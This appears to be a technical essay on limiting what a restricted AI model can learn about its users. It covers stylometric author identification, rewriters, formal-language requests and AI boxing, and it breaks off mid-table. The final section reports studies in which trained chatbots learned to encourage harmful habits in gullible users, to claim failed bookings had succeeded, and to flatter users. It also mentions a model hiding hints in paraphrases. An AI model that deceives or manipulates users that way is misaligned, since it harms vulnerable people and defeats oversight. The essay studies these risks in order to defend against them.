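In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from samples of her writing. It named her as the most likely author of an unpublished column about political television after being given 125 words of it. It also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. For a fantasy novel, it needed a passage of about 500 words.

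Piper had switched off memory and used a private mode. A friend got the same result on another computer, and Piper got it again through the API, which bypasses the chat product. The test failed on friends who had published little under their own names, but some of the wrong guesses named other people in the same circle of friends. Piper attributes this to habits of style that friends share.

Other people repeated the test with mixed results. Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, used a new description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject Stevens had rarely written about. The model named Stevens reliably, but not from the prompt's introduction alone. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who said the model needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her. In another replication, the model named a blogger from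 a long extract of a post but not from much shorter excerpts. It also failed to recognise a different blogger from four college application drafts from 2003.

In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi found that the model correctly identified the author about half the time from a few short messages, two of them translated from Finnish. Translation replaces every function word, so the model probably relied partly on the messages' topic, which was how language models reason.

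These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to publish a test that worked. The prompts also told the model it was taking part in an identification test. One reader of Piper's article suggested the model might guess Piper because Piper is known for running such tests. Stevens's check with the introduction alone is evidence against this explanation, but only in Stevens's case.

### Tests on later models

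In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran much larger tests on newer models, which had no web access, writing samples or lists of candidates. They sent the texts through APIs because, in an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account owner's e-mail address when naming an author.

One test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. If each of the 3,342 reviewers had written the same number of reviews, Fable 5.2's result would mean a min-entropy leakage of at least 10.9 bits from a single review.

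The results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by users with none. For 91 stories, Opus 5.5 had reported not knowing the author's name, and it named none of those authors. A model is therefore unlikely to identify an engineer from style alone if the engineer has published almost nothing. More reasoning helps with people the model knows slightly. Fable 5.2's success rate on Reddit accounts it rated "a little familiar" rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort.

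Length matters too. Fable 5.2 named the authors of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

It is hard to tell how much of this is style. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and guessed the author, it was right 76% of the time. But the full text adds technical detail as well as style. Rewriting the text and testing again is a more direct way to check the effect of style.

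### One question in two rewrites

Suppose the engineer in Leeds sends a follow-up question:

> Hiya, me again!! Tried restraints at 3rd points like u said. 457x191x82 UB, S355, 9.2m span. Getting Mb = 510 kNm now?? Seems abit high tbh, prob done something daft w/ the effective length.

A second model might first paraphrase it sentence by sentence:

> Hello again. I followed your suggestion and added restraints at third points. The beam is a 457 x 191 x 82 UB in S355 with a 9.2 m span. I now get Mb = 510 kNm. This seems rather high, and I may have made a mistake with the effective length.

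It could then restate only the task:

> Check Mb for a 457 x 191 x 82 UB in S355 with a 9.2 m span and restraints at third points. The calculated value is 510 kNm. Check the effective length.

| Clue | After the paraphrase | After the restatement |
|---|---|---|
| "Hiya", "u", "abit", "??" | Gone | Gone |
| Mention of an earlier answer | Still there | Gone |
| Doubt about the result | Still there | Mostly gone |
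| British beam designation | Still there | Still there |
| Level of the question | Still there | Still there |

The paraphrase hides the spelling and slang but still shows that the user is a hesitant person who took the model's last suggestion. The restatement removes most of these cues. It keeps the request to check the effective length because that request points to a likely error, though it also hints that the user is unsure of this step. A formal language would leave even less room for style.

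### Paraphrase by a second model

Desai and colleagues instructed Gemini 4 Argon to paraphrase texts, making the author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. They made two paraphrases of each text and averaged the results.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 private reviews by six researchers | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 41% | 15% |
| Published peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | 15% |
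| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing prevented almost two-thirds of the identifications from private reviews but only about a tenth of those from papers, probably because a paraphrased paper still describes the same research. Paraphrasing also protects famous authors less. For 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the author in 32 cases before paraphrasing and in an average of 27.5 afterwards.

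Text that a model writes from the start seems to reveal much less about who is behind it. A detector labelled 770 of the published reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer for only 1 to 4% of these. This is a reason to restate a request rather than paraphrase it. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers who use AI may be less well known than those who don't.

### Rewriters built to hide the author

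Researchers have also designed rewriters specifically to defeat stylometry. Bao and Carpuat's Keep It Private trains a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for hiding the author's identity, keeping the meaning and writing fluently. JAMDEC extracts keywords from the text, uses small language models to generate many versions that must contain them, and filters the results. RUPTA uses a large language model to anonymise each text separately.

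Ma and colleagues compared these with their own method, Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation (AAST). AAST first summarises each text in vaguer terms. A language model then writes four new versions from the summary, without seeing the original, and software discards the two closest to the original in style. For each text, it provisionally selects one of the remaining versions. It then tries out the alternatives in turn, looking for the lowest value of

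L = 0.6 × (similarity to the same user's other texts) − 0.4 × (similarity to the most similar other users' texts)

The first term makes a user's texts less like one another, and the second keeps them close to what other people write, since they could otherwise become so odd that they stood out. Among versions that score almost equally well, the software picks the one that shares the fewest character sequences with the user's other texts.

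They tested the methods on posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. Each user had two sets of rewritten posts. LUAR took one set and ranked all 250 users by how closely their other set matched it. The table shows how often the right user was in the top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance. The last column is an automatic score out of 100 for how well a single rewrite keeps the original's meaning.

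| Method | 1 post per set | 8 posts | 16 posts | Meaning kept (1 post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 45.6% | 100% | 100% | – |
| RUPTA | 8.4% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 62.1 |
| Keep It Private | 17.6% | 86.4% | 97.8% | 65.4 |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 41.6% | 74.8% | 20.2 |
| AAST | 3.6% | 31.8% | 60.7% | 55.1 |

AAST reduced the attack almost to chance with one post, but with 16, even AAST left a pattern that LUAR could find most of the time. Evidence builds up across posts, as it did when Bao and Carpuat's attack rose from 2% to 93% on unmodified comments. When Ma and colleagues removed the joint selection and kept everything else, the figure for 16 posts rose from 60.7% to 75.1%, with little change in meaning.

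These figures overstate how well AAST works, because it uses LUAR to choose its rewrites. When the attacker was an independent program that counts words and character n-grams, the figure for 16 posts was 79.2% for the originals, 39.8% for JAMDEC and 22.4% for AAST. With one post, AAST (6.4%) did slightly worse than JAMDEC (5.6%). The attacks also compared rewritten posts with other rewritten posts, whereas a language model would compare a rewritten request with whatever original writing it has memorized.

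None of the meaning scores is good enough for a beam calculation. JAMDEC often lost core information, and Keep It Private sometimes broke words into fragments. AAST starts from a vaguer summary, which may be harmless for a post about debt but could turn a 9.2-metre span into "a long beam". AAST also needs other people's texts for its second term, so running it on the engineer's own device would require storing a sample of them there.

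### Rewriting with noise

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. A differentially private rewriter chooses each token at random, using the scores a language model gives to every possible next token. The software clips the scores to a range of width w, divides them by a temperature setting T, and draws a token with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. For any two inputs, the probability of a given token then differs by a factor of at most e^(2w/T).

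The factors multiply over successive tokens. To limit a 60-token rewrite to 10 bits, their product must stay below 1,024, so w/T can't exceed about 0.058. The most likely next token would then be only 6% more likely than the least likely one, and the rewrite would be close to random tokens. A looser limit gives readable text, but the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful.

Researchers therefore often use the randomness without the formal guarantee. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared DP-Prompt, a private paraphrasing method, with their own method, SEAMS, which borrows ideas from differential privacy but has no formal guarantee. They ran DP-Prompt without clipping the scores, as its developers also did in their main experiments.

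SEAMS groups students' forum posts by style. To rewrite a post, one model lists its content in bullet points and another turns the post into a template with the academic content removed. The software then retrieves 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five sets, keeping each student's posts in a single set. A language model writes one version from each set, and the software picks the version closest to a noisy average of all five. The chosen version should keep the general style of similar students' posts but not the student's own style.

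The metric is how high LUAR ranked the true author among thousands of students, compared with chance. A value of 1 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Posts | Original | SEAMS | DP-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| University forum | 70 | 35 | 21 |
| Stanford online courses | 200 | 88 | 54 |
| Stack Exchange, a question site | 124 | 55 | 30 |

DP-Prompt hid authors better than SEAMS and kept slightly more of the meaning on all three datasets. On the university forum, its rewrites scored 91.8 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, against 87.4 for SEAMS. SEAMS preserved style far better because it was designed to produce realistic student data. A technical assistant doesn't need the user's style, so DP-Prompt is the better method to follow for input stripping.

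The protection SEAMS gave again depended heavily on the attacker. On the university forum, it lowered the score of a classifier based on traditional style features only from 6.2 to 5.9. A program that compared meaning instead of style, and searched only among students with a similar style, did almost as well on the rewrites (5.9) as on the originals (6.5), probably because students keep writing about the same courses.

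### What style reveals about unknown writers

A model that can't name the engineer may still infer their age, schooling, first language or mood from the wording. Shi and colleagues note that style can correlate strongly with age and gender, but they give no figures. In one of the tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 based part of its correct guess about a reviewer on British spelling and "faintly non-native syntax". It would have learned something from the same clues even about a reviewer it had never heard of.

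Methods that hide the author can leave such traits in place. AAST deliberately preserves a text's sentiment, and the sentiment label stayed the same for 83 to 88% of rewrites. That suits studies of opinions on Reddit, but an anxious request would often remain anxious. SEAMS keeps the style of the student's group, and one group it found consists of short, polite messages from confused students asking for help.

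Li and colleagues also measured, indirectly, whether signs of confusion survive rewriting. They trained a small model on rewritten Stanford posts to predict how confused students were, then tested it on the original posts. It scored almost as well as a model trained on the originals, losing 0.3 points with SEAMS and 1.1 with DP-Prompt, so both methods kept most of the signs of confusion. When the rewriter saw only a bullet-point summary, the loss was 10.1 points, but similarity of meaning fell to 66 out of 100, compared with about 85 for the other two.

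A developer should therefore test a rewriter on such traits as well as names, by comparing a strong model's guesses from the original request and from the rewritten one.

### The rewriter as a trusted component

Like any filter, the rewriter has to read the original message. If the restricted model did its own rewriting, even in a separate episode, it could change the question or choose words that hint at the user's situation. The stories in Holtzman and West's tests hinted at secret words in a similar way.

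A weak model that runs on the user's own device is a safer paraphraser because it is less able to infer things about the user or hide a message in a paraphrase. The frontier model that Desai and colleagues used as a paraphraser could identify who wrote about 41% of the private reviews it was meant to disguise. Small models can do at least some of this rewriting. Shi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter rewriter, and *Occluded Oculus* (2026) combines a self-hosted 9-billion-parameter model with repeated translation and line-by-line paraphrasing.

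But a weak model is more likely to damage technical text. It may misinterpret Mb, or "correct" an unusual beam designation to a common one. Ordinary software can reduce this risk by replacing numbers, units, symbols and designations with placeholders before the rewrite, checking that each placeholder appears exactly once afterward, and restoring the originals. The text could still pass this check if the model had swapped the span and the buckling resistance or dropped the word "not", so the user should see the rewritten request before it goes to the restricted model.

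The rewriter should also treat every user alike. Given texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Opus 5.5 identified the right company 98% of the time, so a restricted model may well notice that another model has rewritten a request. That reveals nothing about the user if the software rewrites every request with the same model and settings, but if rewriting is optional, it shows that this user chose to hide something. If each user chooses a persona for the rewriter to imitate, the restricted model can link a user's episodes by the persona as easily as by the original style.

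## Requests as fixed forms or formal statements

The strictest kind of input stripping accepts no free text. The user either picks answers on a form or states the problem in a formal language, such as those mathematicians use for computer-checked proofs. Neither format gives the engineer in Leeds a place to apologize or mention maternity leave.

### Counting the bits in a form

A form with k fields of m options each can be filled in m^k ways, so it carries at most k × log₂(m) bits. Five fields of eight options give 5 × 3 = 15 bits, or 32,768 possible forms. If all 8 billion people on Earth sent one, each version would have about 244,000 senders on average, so 15 bits are too few to single out one person. Twelve such fields give 36 bits, which is enough in principle, with more than eight possible forms per person.

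When fields have different numbers of options, the operator adds up the base-2 logarithms of those numbers. An optional field has one extra option, which is to leave it blank, so making all five fields optional raises the limit from 15 bits to 15.8. A box marked "other, please specify" removes the limit.

A form for the engineer's beam could reuse the steel section, grade, span and restraint fields from the fixed record that replaced a free-text summary. These four fields carry at most 19 bits in total. The form can omit the engineer's own figure of 370 kNm, which the engineer can compare with the answer afterwards, so the model receives no sign that anyone was unsure.

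Even on a 15-bit form, a user stands out if no one else chooses the same odd combination of options. The operator can reduce this risk by merging rare options. The form should also leave out any question about whether a colleague will check the result.

Three linked 15-bit forms carry up to 45 bits, which is again enough to single out one person. They carry less if the user is only adjusting one design. If the second and third forms each change one field of the previous form, there are 5 × 7 = 35 possible changes each time, or 5.1 bits, and the three forms together carry about 25 bits.

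### Problems stated in a formal language

Unlike a form, which can handle only the problems its designer foresaw, a formal language lets users state new ones. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a user writes a theorem's statement as computer code and puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go. A person or an AI system then replaces "sorry" with a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

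A circuit designer can similarly specify which output a circuit must give for each input. With n yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, the specification is a table of 2^n answers, so it carries at most 2^n bits, which is 16 bits for four inputs and 1,024 for ten. If the rows are in a fixed order, everyone who wants the same circuit sends the same table, so the table can't show the sender's personal style.

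A Lean statement has no comparable limit except its length. It can also contain ordinary words, in comments and in the names programmers choose.

### Normalisation

Software can remove much of this by normalising the code, which means rewriting it in a standard way. Suppose a mathematician submits this invented statement:

```
-- for my Kyoto talk, referee wants this by Monday
theorem polygon_bound (sides : ℕ) (big : 3 ≤ sides) :
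    sides + 1 ≤ sides * 2 := by sorry
```

The software deletes the comment, replaces the names with numbered ones, standardises the spacing, and puts numbers before variables in sums and products:

```
theorem t0 (v0 : ℕ) (v1 : 3 ≤ v0) : 1 + v0 ≤ 2 * v0 := by sorry
```

The formal statement no longer mentions the talk, the referee or the word "polygon". But it still requires v0 to be at least 3, even though the inequality is true from 1 upwards, and this unnecessary condition hints that the writer was thinking about polygons.

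*Style, Not Self* (2026) describes a similar procedure for program code. It deletes comments, renames local variables v0, v1 and so on, and regenerates the layout from the syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code fit together. It leaves text in quotation marks unchanged, so error messages keep the author's wording. *SCOPE* (2025) also sorts the terms of sums and products and works out constant expressions, so "x = 5 * 3" and "result = 3 * 5" become identical.

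Normalisation can't completely remove style from programs in general, as *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) proves. If two authors' programs do the same thing but still differ after anonymization, an observer who knows which author the difference comes from can use it to tell the programs apart. A perfect anonymizer would therefore have to turn all equivalent programs into the same text and keep other programs distinct. Comparing its outputs would then show whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

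They also tested normalisation, imitation of other people's style, and obfuscation on code by 30 developers. All three worked at first but were much less effective against an attacker who had trained on altered code. Even with the strongest obfuscator, this attacker identified the right developer up to 24% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance.

A theorem statement is much shorter than most programs, so there is less room for style, but the writer still has choices. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) compared 137 pairs of Lean statements that expressed the same textbook result and still differed after normalisation. Software could prove at least 67 of the pairs equivalent. A normaliser that only renames and reorders would not remove such differences.

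### What stays in a normalised request

A formal statement still shows which problem the user chose, and for the mathematician whose graphs only a dozen people study, that choice reveals nearly everything. The statement also shows how difficult the problem is. A routine exercise suggests that the user is a student, and a run of exercises from one chapter suggests a particular course.

A clock or file date in the context can reveal when a request was made, even though the statement itself doesn't. Software can withhold both and release requests in batches at fixed hours, so that a request sent at three in the morning looks like any other. It can't hide the date completely if the problem comes from a paper published last week.

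Errors can also reveal how experienced the writer is. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. Beginners often forget such rules, so a statement that fails only at 0 suggests that its writer is new to Lean, whatever its variables are called.

### Translation by a separate model

Few engineers can write Lean, so a separate model may have to translate their requests, a task called autoformalisation. The operator has to trust this translator because, like a paraphraser, it reads the original message. It can also hide a beginner's errors from the restricted model, which sees only the translation.

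Lean can check that a translation is a well-formed statement, but not that it matches what the user meant. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of well-formed translations failed a check of their meaning. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of translations changed the meaning in some way.

Zhang and colleagues tested translation systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. Two language models judged whether each translation was faithful, and in a separate sample their verdicts matched those of most human reviewers 91.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 alone judged the translations from the two newest systems.

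| Translator | Compiles | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, Lean's error messages and another model's drafts | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The newest systems are probably better than 83%. When stronger models reviewed the 54 translations by Astra and Opus that had compiled but failed the judge, they found only four real errors. That would put both systems at about 94%, but nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and the models may have seen these textbooks in training.

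Lean's error messages help a model translate, but if it keeps editing until the errors stop, it may end up with a different theorem. When the messages were the only tool, the number of GPT-5.2's translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number judged faithful rose only from 45 to 127. Among translations made with access to the error messages, 82.9% of those finished in one or two steps were faithful, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. An operator could therefore send translations that took many steps back to the user.

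Research mathematics is harder to translate. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested the translation of whole theorems with their proofs, allowing four attempts at each. Anthropic's Claude Code preserved the meaning in 41.9% of cases on its own and 79.8% with Ganesh's system added. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 34.1% and 62.4%.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 statements that didn't match their intended meaning.

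| Kind of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source states |
| Lean's definitions | 103 | Forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 |
| Unstated conventions | 23 | The source means "for large enough N" but doesn't say so |
| Faulty retelling | 15 | A later source drops "at most" from the original problem |
| Lean's grammar | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
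| Error in the source's mathematics | 1 | The original question isn't the one intended |

Human experts review every statement in the collection, but an audit of 100 statements found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven changed the problem slightly but left it at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

A prover works on the statement it receives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version doesn't exclude 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A prover could correctly disprove it without showing anything about Fermat's actual theorem.

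The opposite error is harder to notice because the user gets the answer they hoped for. *The Faithfulness Gap* considers the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. In the faithful version, there is some x where the function's value is at least as high as at every y. If a translator swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof.

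Even experts can formalise the wrong question. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that their system solved a version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list in which the functions were real-valued. Green then explained that the question was about complex-valued functions. The team found a likely counterexample to that version by numerical search, and the system proved that it was a counterexample.

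In engineering, such an error could be dangerous. If a translator turns "restrained at midspan" into "restrained at third points", the longest unsupported length of the Leeds beam appears to be about 3.1 m instead of 4.6 m. The model's calculation is then correct for the description it received but overstates the real beam's resistance.

Several checks can catch such errors before the restricted model receives the statement. When Tsoukalas and colleagues had a model translate 492 open questions about number sequences, their system first had to prove that each definition produced the sequence's known opening terms. An automated prover can also look for an easy proof or disproof, and finding one often means that the translation is wrong. The user can read the statement too, but this becomes impractical when the statement relies on many new definitions. Xena mentions a formal statement of the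 Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library.

### A prover that reads only Lean

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works entirely from formal input. Each episode starts with one statement. The model reads Lean's current list of assumptions and goals, proposes a proof step, and reads the new list. The episode ends when the model finds a proof or runs out of time. The lists never include comments, but they do include variable names, which an operator would still have to normalise.

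Experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini, a general-purpose model, suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted. A slightly improved version proved 48.7% of a test set of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*.

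For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains for days on variations of the statement it receives, which changes its weights. An operator who wants each episode to start from a blank state has to discard those changes afterwards.

Formal input restricts what AlphaProof can learn about a user, but the system may still know about people from its training data. Its developers first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on some 80 million formal statements that another model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. People wrote much of this material and chose which problems were worth posing. AlphaProof Nexus, the newer system that Tsoukalas and colleagues used, is less restricted in both respects because it is built around Gemini and accepts notes in ordinary language along with the Lean file.

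### Data from a world without humans

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* quotes and builds on a much stricter standard for training data, proposed by the AI safety researcher known as Davidad. Under this standard, developers should use only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where atoms followed different laws and the AI had been built by octopus-like minds with a silicon-based chemistry. The software must also run without a clock, a network connection or random numbers, so that it receives no other information about the outside world. Davidad's model case is a system that plays Go against itself and uses those games as its training data.

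If an input is equally likely in both worlds, seeing it can't change the odds between them, so it carries log₂(1) = 0 bits about which one the system is in. An input that is a thousand times as likely in our world gives about 10 bits of evidence for our world. The input "457 x 191 x 82 UB" would give far more than 10 bits.

Pure mathematics comes closer to the standard, but one reader of the post doubted that it could reveal nothing, because the format and range of the problems people choose would still reveal something about human technology and psychology.

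Another reader objected that useful engineering data fails the test. To design a faster processor, a system would need to know in detail how present factories work, which tools are available, how compilers behave, and what its customers want, probably described in English. Only a few narrow optimisation problems would look the same in the other universe. The post's author, who had claimed that the method did not reduce performance, conceded that this might be a big concern but thought it worth testing how much a confined system could do. The author also considered knowledge of human technology reasonably safe, which abandons Davidad's standard.

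The same test applies to users instead of universes. A request that every user is equally likely to send carries no information about who sent it. The 19-bit beam form doesn't meet that standard either, because engineers work on different beams, but the beam is its only source of information about the sender.

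## How a model behaves when it knows less about its user

Limiting what a model learns about its user is worthwhile only if the model then behaves better. Researchers have tested models with and without information about users in experiments on manipulation, flattery and persuasion, and the benefit of withholding that information depends heavily on the behaviour. It can't prevent a trick that works on nearly everyone, since the model can use the trick without knowing anything about the user. But a model has to tell users apart to treat some worse than others, so withholding information can help prevent unequal treatment.

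### Picking out the users who can be fooled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chat models to please simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to follow and the bottom-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the test situations at the start.

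In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Most users preferred sound advice. A minority, whose background notes hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one conversation, a trained model told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from the pharmacy was a clever plan.

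Standard tests did not detect the change. After training with the 2% minority, the model scored the same as before on two benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one for toxic language.

Williams and colleagues also tested how obvious the cue had to be, this time with half of the users susceptible. In one version, the notes said nothing about gullibility, but susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. In another version, there were no notes, and the two groups' messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but had no trouble after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, so that the model had to judge from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with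 susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

The results with subtle cues support limiting each episode to one request. The favourite-colour result suggests that a filter could remove every sign of gullibility and still leave some harmless detail that correlates with it. For example, engineers in small offices, where nobody checks the work, might mostly design small beams. The steel section on the 19-bit beam form would then give the model a clue about who is working alone.

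Limiting how many bits a model can learn about its user could hardly prevent it from identifying susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, finding out whether a user is one of them takes only 0.14 bits on average.

### When the model can't tell users apart

If a filter did remove every cue, the model would have to treat all users alike, and training would favour whichever behaviour earned more on average. Let p be the share of susceptible users, g the extra reward that a harmful answer earns from each of them, and l the reward it loses with each other user. Harmful answers pay if

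p × g > (1 − p) × l

If 2% of users are susceptible and the model can't tell which ones, it gains from treating everyone badly only if the gain from each susceptible user is more than 49 times the loss from each other user. If half are susceptible, the gain only has to exceed the loss. Hiding the cues therefore protects a small vulnerable minority well, but if most users are susceptible, it could lead the model to treat everyone badly, including people it would otherwise have left alone.

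In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book flights, hotels or events with a tool that always failed, and no user could see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter dishonest conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Neither tactic required personal details about the user. A technical assistant could similarly tell any user that it had run a calculation it had skipped.

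The paper points out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Input stripping would put a model in much the same position with its users.

These experiments used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The experiments show that targeting can emerge from training on user ratings, but not how common it is in products.

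### Agreement with the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from 38 American students who took their ordinary questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The conversations came to about 34,000 tokens per student. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

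Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile that software had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
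| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the far longer history it came from. A length cap that replaces a long chat with a short profile could therefore make these models more sycophantic. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the facts. In the two models they checked, sycophancy didn't depend on how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

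The researchers also filled the context with unrelated synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the real history had a similar effect. Removing personal details wouldn't have prevented this part of the increase, but shortening the context might have. The Llama figures are less reliable because many of the long contexts made that model write gibberish, and the researchers excluded them.

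Information about the user mattered more when the models explained political issues. Students used a four-point scale to rate how closely explanations by Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views. A chat history made no significant difference to the ratings by itself. But when it let the model infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when the model could infer nothing.

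A beam check has a correct answer, so a model has less room to flatter the user than when it gives personal advice, but it can still do so. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often abandoned correct factual answers when users asked "Are you sure?", and agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. An engineer who writes "I make the buckling resistance 370 kNm" is stating a belief in the first person, and a form that omits the engineer's figure keeps the model from simply agreeing with it.

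Users remember earlier sessions even when the model keeps no record of them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice, and the effects differed between the summaries and the description. An engineer who gets good answers for a month may therefore start checking them less carefully, even if every episode starts from a blank state.

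### Persuasion with and without personal data

Early studies of personalised persuasion had conflicting results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, across studies totalling 1,788 participants. Hackenburg and Margetts, also in 2024, found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against treating that result as final, because stronger models or different methods might succeed.

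In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute written debate. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of moving towards their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without them.

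That much-quoted figure compares a model that has personal data with a human who doesn't, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The study was too small to tell whether the effect is large or nonexistent.

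*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to measure small effects. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others had also been trained on data that included nine demographic and political facts about each participant. A conversation without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and personalisation added 0.43 points. The table compares this gain with those from other changes, though their starting points differ.

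| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
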